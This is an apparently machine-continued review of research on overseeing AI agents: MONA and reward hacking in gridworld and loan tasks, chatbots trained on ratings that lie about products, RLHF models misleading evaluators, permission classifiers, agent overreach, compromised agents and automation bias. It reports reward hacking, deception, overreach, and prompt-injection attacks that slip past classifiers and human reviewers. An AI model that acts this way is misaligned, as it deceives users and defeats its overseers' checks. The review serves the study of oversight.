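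### Noisy approval and the optimization horizon

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, has no language model. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and pushes boxes towards a hole in the corner. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game as soon as it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can earn two points by blocking the camera with a box and then putting both boxes in.

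This world is simple enough for Farquhar and colleagues to calculate ideal approval. They worked out the best strategy under a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for the second box, and scored each position by how well that strategy would do from there. To imitate poor foresight, they added random errors to these scores. They also varied the optimization horizon from one move to all fifty moves of the game.

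With ideal approval and a horizon of one, the agent put a single box in the hole. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even under heavy noise, some horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

Finding that horizon is easy only for someone who already knows the hack, because the right horizon depends on how complicated the hack is. In a modified grid, blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, and hacking first appeared at longer horizons when blocking it took more boxes. Farquhar and colleagues note that outside a toy world, designers will not know how complicated the hack is and will have to choose a cautious horizon.

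The experimenters added the noise to a single table of scores, so the error at each position seems to have stayed the same throughout the run and could not average out, which made the noise harsher than ordinary inconsistency. It was milder than a systematic misunderstanding, because errors at different positions were independent and as likely to be too low as too high. A person who didn't understand the camera's purpose would instead overrate every position with a box in front of it.

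Even this kind of noise made hacking harder to prevent when the errors in the approval scores were very large, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points (a box is worth 1 point). An agent trained with such scores was worse at avoiding hacking than an agent with no approval, although the agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task. If safety were the only concern, an overseer this unreliable would do better to give no scores.

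Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether MONA works only because its agents never discover the hack. They started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this habit and taught the intended behaviour in about as much training as a new agent needed. In the programming environment, agents trained with MONA and agents trained ordinarily both tried multi-step hacks, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

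### How a frozen model brought the hack back

In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues then used a frozen model to set the approval. The model read each summary and accepted or rejected the application, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but nationality began to affect the decisions again.

This happened without a secret code because the frozen model, like most readers, is more likely to reject an applicant after a discouraging summary. Under the labels, English applicants should be rejected, so more decisions are rewarded when summaries are discouraging for English applicants and encouraging for Welsh ones. The frozen model can average at most 0.4 points if the summaries reveal nothing about nationality, but could average up to 1 if they convey it perfectly. The approval therefore immediately gives the agent up to 0.6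 extra points for revealing nationality. Previously, the agent could learn the hack only if reward from the second step was passed back to the first. Once the first step's score included the outcome, a myopic agent could learn it as a single-step hack.

A further test suggests that an agent in ordinary training also starts by exploiting how models normally read a summary, and only later develops a hack that needs both steps to work together. When Farquhar and colleagues gave such an agent's early summaries to a frozen model, the frozen model's decisions earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own. The gap widened later in training because the agent had learned to read its own hints better than the frozen model could.

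### An overseer that learns from examples

No formula exists for the ideal score of a step in real work, so a practical overseer would have to learn from examples. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, built overseers of this kind. The paper first compares ordinary training with MONA under ideal approval:

| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
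| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team had already published, so they confirm what the released files contain but are not an independent replication. For the last row, the only new one, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One estimated the probability that a move was part of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

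The agent never hacked, but it also failed to do the task in about 88% of games. Heath attributes this to too little training. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one random seed. The best run had 1,536 steps. As the paper acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The 0% hacking rate would be evidence about the effect of approval only if an agent given ordinary training learned to hack within the same 1,536 steps.

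Farquhar and colleagues had met the same difficulty in an environment they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each knew the most it should pay. The experimenters expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.01 or 0.0001 to show whether their limit was low or high. But they settled on competitive bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so the comparison could not show a benefit from MONA. The experimenters blamed the learning set-up, which had two learners and much longer games.

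Heath's overseer also had an advantage that many people would lack, because its classifiers were trained on moves that someone had already sorted into intended behaviour and hacking. The setup therefore did not reproduce the cases MONA is meant for, in which the overseer does not recognise the hack.

### The case for hindsight

All these results favour keeping outcomes out of the approval. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for putting them in, on the grounds that an AI can corrupt its evaluator's forecast. A shopping chatbot, for instance, can earn a good rating by making the customer too optimistic about a product. The paper distinguishes two ways to value a conversation:

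foresight value = E[U] over the world as the evaluator believes it to be

hindsight value = E[U] over the world as a simulator represents it

U is how much the customer benefits from what follows. The chatbot's words affect the evaluator's beliefs, so training on the foresight value can reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. The simulator can infer what the product is like without reading the conversation, so the chatbot cannot gain by misleading it, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong about the product.

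Liang and colleagues trained Meta's small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot saw the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet their requirement scored −1. If the purchase met it, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcome and rated the service.

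When the rating came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while usefulness fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When the simulated customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement before the rating, both measures rose and the chatbot admitted that no television qualified.

The researchers then tested the finished chatbots with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement for the product, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable and chose whether to return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

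| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Usefulness | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

At first, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave such poor advice that its customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and how useful the advice turned out to be.

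These people misjudged the consequences because only the chatbot could see the products' features, and it gave false information about them. Anyone with the full product list could easily have predicted the disappointment. The study therefore doesn't show how well people forecast when they have the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight may reduce sycophancy but allows multi-step hacks again, as the frozen model did. They think that, for highly capable systems, it will be safer to keep basing approval on foresight and to address sycophancy in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools for checking an answer.

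The two sets of results are compatible because the outcomes differ in quality. In the shopping task, the outcome measures almost exactly what the customer wants, and the chatbot can't change which features a television has. In the loan task, the labels reward the use of nationality, which the overseer wanted to exclude. Hindsight helps when the outcome measure is sound and the agent can't alter it. But an agent working on a company's computers can often edit the tests, logs and reports that someone would use to judge the outcome. Liang and colleagues say that long, multi-stage processes may need more adaptive forms of simulation than the ones they tried.

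### Human evaluators after training

In an earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training on approval affects the people who judge the results. The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Evaluators judged a model's work from before and after this training. For questions about a long passage, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the model arguing for one of them. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

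| Task and training score | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong work they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, scored by a model of general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

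Inattention does not explain the change. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After training, wrong programs passed all three to five tests the evaluators wrote, whereas before training a wrong program typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators depended more on their tests.

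Although the paper is about human approval, no person scored the model during training. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem, and the model learned to write programs that passed them. This reward imitated a hurried reviewer fairly well. It correlated with human judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's judgments and another's.

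*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on the question-answering results. It examines the code and finds that the scoring models were not given the passage the question was about, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage. According to a check by another language model, this was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases, so the model being trained had little to learn except how to be convincing.

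When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both models the full passage, training with the general preference score raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return, so the missing text did not fully explain the hacking. They corrected only this setting, one of three, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. One of the original researchers told them that the passage was withheld deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

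The human error rates still hold, because people did accept those wrong answers. The criticism casts doubt on how often normal training would produce such answers. It affects the programming result less, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the critics think that effect may be inflated too. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

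### Approval without people

More recent work studies agents rather than single answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents in gridworlds that each have a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe behaviour. Training reliably increased the reward, but it did not improve safety and sometimes made it worse. The paper concludes that better exploration and better assignment of credit to earlier steps may not be enough to fix this. It does not test step-level approval, so it provides further evidence of the problem but not of whether MONA would fix it.

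The main gap in the MONA experiments is that no human overseer supplied the approval. Language models graded the tests and the loan summaries, and a formula produced the scores in Camera Dropbox. The formula started from the right answer, and its only errors were random. In the studies by Liang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, people judged conversations, answers and programs from models that had already finished training. They did not score an agent's individual steps, and their judgments were not used to train one.

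The results depend on which way an overseer errs. The test grader's scores did not depend on coverage and the loan monitor's did not depend on tone, so neither rewarded the first step of the hack. MONA can work with such an overseer, but it would fail with one who favored the first step. A person with two minutes to grade ten tests might well prefer short, obviously correct ones to a varied set that takes effort to check, and MONA would then train the agent to write the short ones. Before training any agent, researchers could check for this preference by having people grade the test suites from the programming experiment and comparing the scores for easy and thorough ones.

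## Experiments where the danger is visible in the request

Some requests, such as a command that plainly destroys data or a purchase nobody asked for, contain an obvious reason to refuse them. Judging them takes little foresight, because the reviewer doesn't have to predict the agent's later steps. Better foresight wouldn't help a reviewer who misses these requests, because the mistake happens before they try to predict anything.

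### One dangerous command in each session

In the largest test of this kind, Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each tester's session. A research vendor hired the 1,053 testers for a coding study and gave them a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the planted command was harmless because Anthropic had changed only the text of the prompt.

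Against the testers' 143 refusals (13.6%), Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
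| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that a human check would have added little. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. A company that assumed the two made errors independently would have expected testers to catch about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, rather than 6.

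Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions got longer, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The obvious explanation is fatigue or habit, but the late figure may also come from less careful testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

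Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless requests in this experiment, or how often the classifier blocked them. Without those figures, nobody can calculate their sensitivity, d′. If testers refused 4% of harmless requests early in a session and 0.7% later, their d′ was about 0.8 throughout, and the fall from 17% to 5% would mean only that they had become more willing to approve requests. If they refused the same share of harmless requests at both times, they had become worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

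Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about language models, found it plausible that the classifier is safer than constant human approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation and pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. The testers' background is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in the chart caption.

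The testers also had nothing of their own to protect. Someone who reads a destructive command in a disposable environment may reasonably conclude that it can't do much damage. A developer working on their own code has more reason to read carefully, but deadlines and familiar tools also make it tempting to approve commands without reading them closely. The experiment can't show which influence is stronger.

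Most importantly, the experiment tests attention more than foresight. Willison describes a contrasting case in which a third-party package includes instructions for the agent to download some model files with a separate tool before running the tests, and that tool steals data. The download command looks routine, and Willison wasn't sure that any version of the classifier could stop the attack. The 89% result is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would handle requests whose danger isn't visible in the request itself.

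Some of the classifier's misses came from a lack of information. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public. The miss rate for these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Neither figure describes normal use, because the attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour. Still, the improvement shows that even a reviewer that doesn't get tired needs context, such as where a file is being sent, to judge an action.

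### Actions that go beyond the task

A user can also see from a request that the agent is doing something they never asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel arrangements. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 scripted actions. The other seven were overreach, which Yan defines as going beyond the assigned task.

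The prompts described each action in plain language. In one, the agent asked to book a 6:00 AM airport ride for $35, which the task required, and in another it asked to add $12 of travel insurance, which was not part of the task. Participants could therefore recognise overreach by comparing each request with the task.

Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model judged each action first, and 44 participants decided only the ten it referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the third, 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began. The table gives the share of overreach requests that people approved when a prompt appeared.

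| Action beyond the task | Every action reviewed | Model refers doubtful actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
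| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and about 94% of the required ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two. They spent an average of only 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

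Without the airport call, the 40.3% figure falls to 32.4%. A call to confirm a flight does no harm and might help, so a participant could approve it after careful thought. Calling that approval an error confuses what the task authorised with what the user would like. Yan separates the two and counts an action as overreach based only on what the task authorised.

Some approvals did conflict with what participants had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. In the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that concerned an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have clicked carelessly or changed their minds when they saw the actual case, and Yan's data don't show which. The money was also imaginary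 and the messages invented, so participants had little to lose by approving.

The model's referrals didn't make people more careful. Participants knew from their instructions that the assistant would go ahead on its own when an action seemed to match the task and would check with them only in doubtful cases, so a prompt was itself a mild warning. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved them 46.1% of the time.

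### Why standing rules did worse

Rules made in advance should help an inattentive reviewer, because they still apply when the reviewer's attention lapses. Yan's third group set one rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each, they could let the assistant act automatically, require it to ask first or forbid the action.

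Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the other 26, 10 allowed the actions and 16 forbade them. Participants therefore still had to answer prompts for most decisions, as if they had made no rule.

Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, the rules automatically blocked 31 and allowed 15. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. In total, 148 actions went ahead, or about 60%, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimates the gap in blocking at 20.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

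The rules gave little protection because the rule-writers chose "ask" so often, but that doesn't explain why they did worse than people with no rules. If they had all chosen "ask" for every action and then answered the prompts like the first group, the result would have been the same 40%. They did worse because, when prompted, they approved each of the seven actions more often than the first group did.

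Selection could explain part of this. Cautious people who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category, which left more permissive people in the count. But counting all 245 cases removes this problem, and the rule-writers still let through 60%. The comparison is also weaker because Yan later added participants to this group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among those recruited while assignment was still random, the gap was larger, at 25 points, but that comparison included only 16 rule-writers.

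People may have approved more after writing rules because they felt they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they stopped.

Broad categories also meant that firm rules could block useful actions. Three of the four categories contained both required actions and overreach, so "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. The "never" rules that participants set did block 11 required actions. In the fourth category, private data, every action in the script was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. The others didn't know what requests would come, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open. Setting a standing rule also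 takes foresight, because it means predicting the whole range of requests the rule will cover.

### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

Yan's assistant described its actions truthfully. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker has compromised the agent and it misleads its user. They recruited 303 people, most of whom used language models every day or frequently. Each person worked through three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or arranging travel. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

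The answer depended on the kind of warning participants received:

| Warning | Noticed something questionable |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted work when output was suspicious | 25.0% |

With only the opening notice, 2.7% of people correctly said what was wrong. Only 24% remembered seeing the notice. Even with the alert, which appeared at the suspicious output and had to be acknowledged, three-quarters of the reports mentioned no suspicion.

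Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as noticing, which raises these rates. No group worked with an uncompromised agent, so the rates also include an unknown number of people who would have reported something odd even if the agent had not been compromised. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, one nearly equal and one with most participants in the first group, so the differences in rates between warnings are less certain than the finding that rates were low overall.

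Inattention was only part of the problem, because people also need a practical way to check whether what the agent tells them is true. The alert helped much more when it interrupted a task whose output was easy to check. Detection rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel planning and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking.

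Participants who missed the deception often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the warnings made the system feel safer. People who had expected to be good at spotting problems noticed the deception 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the less confident, a difference that could easily be chance.

Technical professionals noticed slightly less often than other participants under every type of warning (6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice, for example). Li and colleagues conclude that expertise can make people more vulnerable, because experts judge the quality of the output and take the process behind it for granted. Gaps of two to four points between groups this small are weak evidence that expertise does harm, but they give reason to doubt that technical knowledge alone would have solved the problem.

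These tasks require more of a person than Anthropic's planted commands do, because part of the evidence was often outside the final output, in a document or message the user would have had to open. The low detection rates therefore include both people who didn't look and people who looked but couldn't easily check.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied this kind of failure in cockpits and hospitals long before language-model agents existed. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total.

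Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, where they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Approving a destructive command at a permission prompt is an error of commission. Failing to notice that the agent never made a backup is closer to an error of omission, and per-action approval does little to prevent it, because no prompt appears for an action the agent doesn't propose. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti cite, people found it harder to detect targets an AI had missed than targets it had wrongly reported.

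Complacency is a related problem in which a person monitors a system too little because they expect it to work, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. Some researchers treat it as separate from automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that the two overlap and come from the same underlying processes of attention and decision. This account fits permission prompts well, since a developer who is thinking about a bug accepts the agent's proposal as sensible after only a glance at the prompt.

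Estimates of the effect's size differ widely, partly because studies use different baselines. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that faulty decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. If clinicians would otherwise be wrong in 20% of cases, the faulty software would raise that to about 25%. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians.

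Other experiments found much larger effects. Romeo and Conti report that wrong automated diagnoses reduced cardiology fellows' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms from about 85% to 42%, and other physicians' from 86% to 27%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

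The mammogram figures compare accuracy on images with wrong suggestions to accuracy on images with right ones. Right suggestions raise accuracy, so the drop overstates how much wrong suggestions lower it compared with working alone. The researchers also encouraged trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

A simpler task shows more clearly that people can follow bad advice that contradicts evidence they are able to judge. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells. People working alone misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong only 4% of the time, so they could evidently judge those samples unaided. People who had the AI's recommendations misclassified them 35% of the time. Warning participants that the AI could be wrong lowered that rate only to 32%.

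In some experiments, people deferred to AI less readily. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 25 of 150 participants (16.7%) accepted an AI's wrong estimate of the probability that someone was guilty. Romeo and Conti also cite experiments that found no general automation bias. In one, participants followed advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

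Having a stake in the work may matter particularly in the agent studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while all four that found no bias used experts doing a task from their own field. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants resemble the online workers more than the experts, so developers protecting their own systems might do better than they did. However, the radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts working with familiar material, and experience reduced their errors without eliminating them.

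A permission prompt also puts people at a disadvantage because they see the agent's proposal before forming their own view. Romeo and Conti describe experiments in which people who saw the AI's suggestion first followed wrong suggestions more often than people who judged the case first. Requiring an initial judgment is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept advice. These techniques reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Developers use an agent to avoid working out each command themselves, so requiring an initial judgment every time would be impractical. They could do it for a few important decisions, such as which data a migration should be allowed to change.

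### When dangerous requests are rare

Dangerous requests are usually rare in real work, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This happens partly out of habit and partly because refusing doubtful requests is less worthwhile when nearly all of them are safe.

Signal detection theory shows how this can happen without any loss of ability. Suppose that each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, measured as a number. Safe requests produce impressions that average 0, dangerous ones produce impressions that average d′, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses anything above a threshold t. The threshold that minimises the expected cost of errors is

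t = d′/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) × (C₁/C₂)] / d′

where p is the share of dangerous requests, C₁ the cost of refusing a safe one, and C₂ the cost of approving a dangerous one. As p falls, the threshold rises. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives:

| Dangerous requests | Cost of an unsafe approval relative to a wrongful rejection | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
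| 1 in 2 | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 times | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 times | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and concentration are the same in every row, but how dangerous a request must seem before they refuse it changes. If only ten requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who kept the first row's threshold would refuse about 167 requests, of which about eight would be dangerous. Few developers would tolerate so many needless refusals for long. If one unsafe approval could delete a production database, the last row might be the right policy, but a reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless prompts and no disaster may act as if refusing a safe request were just as bad as approving a dangerous one.

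Direct evidence from people working with AI is limited. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of faces while an AI advised them. When fewer of the pairs were mismatches, people developed a response bias, a greater readiness to give one answer. This is the kind of change the formula describes, though matching faces is a different skill from reading commands.

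Better agents could make their reviewers less vigilant, because dangerous requests would become rarer and people would trust the agent more. In the model above, with equal costs, reducing dangerous requests from 10% to 1% of the total raises the share of them that the reviewer approves from about 54% to 90%. Unsafe approvals then fall from about 54 to 9 per 1,000 requests, which is a sixfold improvement. It would have been tenfold if the reviewer had stayed as vigilant as before.

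Anthropic's design comes closest to ordinary conditions, because each session contained one planted command among many prompts. After 50 prompts, a dangerous one came as a surprise. But the number of earlier prompts, the time spent working and the testers' trust in the agent all increased together, so rarity may not be the only cause of the fall to 5%. Overreach was much more common in Yan's study, making up 39% of the prompts when people reviewed everything and 70% when the model referred only doubtful actions. The higher share didn't improve blocking, perhaps because both shares were high enough for people to expect some bad requests.

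A study in which half the requests are bad, like the comparison of approval displays by Hossain and colleagues, probably overestimates how much danger people would catch at work. Participants soon learn that refusing is often right, and they have reason to read every request. Such a study is better suited to comparing displays, because each group faces the same mix of requests. Even then, a display that helps people who are looking for trouble may not help people who have stopped reading the requests.

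Researchers accept this weakness partly because studying rare events takes many participants. Anthropic needed 1,053 people to obtain 1,053 decisions about a dangerous command, whereas Yan obtained 238 decisions about overreach from 34 people. A compromise that needs fewer participants would be to compare many displays using frequent bad requests, then test the best one or two in long sessions where a bad request appears once.

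## Experiments where the harm depends on other steps

A careful reader can reject a plainly destructive command from its text alone. But careful reading would not have exposed the problem with the earlier request to send an auditor raw invoice rows instead of summary totals. The agent had copied the rows into the file because it followed instructions planted in a vendor's note, and the request did not show where the file's contents came from.

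Hossain and colleagues contrast cumulative violations like this one with local violations, which a reviewer can recognise from the proposed action and its details. A transfer to someone the user has ruled out is a local violation. Highlighting the recipient's name would expose that transfer, but in the invoice case it would only reassure the reviewer, because the auditor is the right recipient. Every fact the reviewer needs already exists when the agent asks, so they have to connect those facts but don't have to predict what the agent will do next.

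### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows the reviewer how the steps connect. It quotes the user's restriction word for word and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement just above the buttons shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The display doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. They can also open the recorded events behind the statement.

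To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

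| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests rejected | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

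Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first display to the last. Supplying more facts accounted for nearly three-quarters of that fall. Stating the consequence accounted for the other 8.3 points, but this part is uncertain. After adjusting for the task, its length and the order of requests, Hossain and colleagues estimated this difference at −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8, which includes both a large benefit and no benefit.

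People who saw more were also stricter, which would have lowered unsafe approvals even if their judgment had been no better. The sensitivity measure d′ shows how well people told unsafe requests from acceptable ones, separately from how strict they were. Calculated from each group's overall rates, it rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8 with the fuller displays, so judgment did improve. If the first group had been as strict as the last but no better at telling requests apart, it would still have approved about 43% of the unsafe requests. On this rough estimate, strictness explains about 12 percentage points of the fall in unsafe approvals, and better judgment explains about 18.

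The better decisions took twice as long, an extra 17 seconds each, which would add about 28 minutes for someone who answers 100 prompts. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0. Compared with the log, the stated consequence saved about five seconds per decision but hardly changed the workload, presumably because people still had to read the evidence.

### The errors that remained

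People approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests, even with all the relevant facts on the screen. The breakdown below shows where these errors occurred. Its last two rows overlap with the others.

| Unsafe request | Approved with the log | Approved with the consequence stated |
|---|---|---|
| Local violation | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violation | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
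| Any violation in a 12-step task | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation that depends on several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Recognising a local violation takes no knowledge of earlier steps, yet people approved 25% of them with the log and 17.5% with the consequence stated. Difficulty in connecting steps therefore can't be the only problem. Some participants may have skimmed the request, or read it without noticing that it conflicted with the restriction. The approval rate for cumulative violations was only 10 or 11 percentage points higher. If the causes of the local errors affected both types equally, the need to connect steps raised the approval rate fairly little, though with so few cases this is only a guess.

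Stating the consequence in one sentence made no difference when a violation ran through several intermediate steps. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a sentence is too short for such cases and suggest a small diagram of how each file was derived. But their results don't show that long chains are harder to judge, since with the log, people approved 23% of these violations, compared with 36% of cumulative violations overall.

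The study also doesn't show how much the user's restriction and the log of events each helped, because the third display, which reduced unsafe approvals by 10.8 points, added both at once. A reviewer who has never seen the words "summary totals only" has little reason to refuse the invoice file, even if they know its history well. Repeating the user's instruction in each prompt would be much easier than showing a log, but the study can't be used to estimate how much of the benefit that would bring.

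Twenty people per display is a small sample, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Error rates may also be higher in ordinary work, where bad requests are rarer than in the experiment.

### Where the stated consequence comes from

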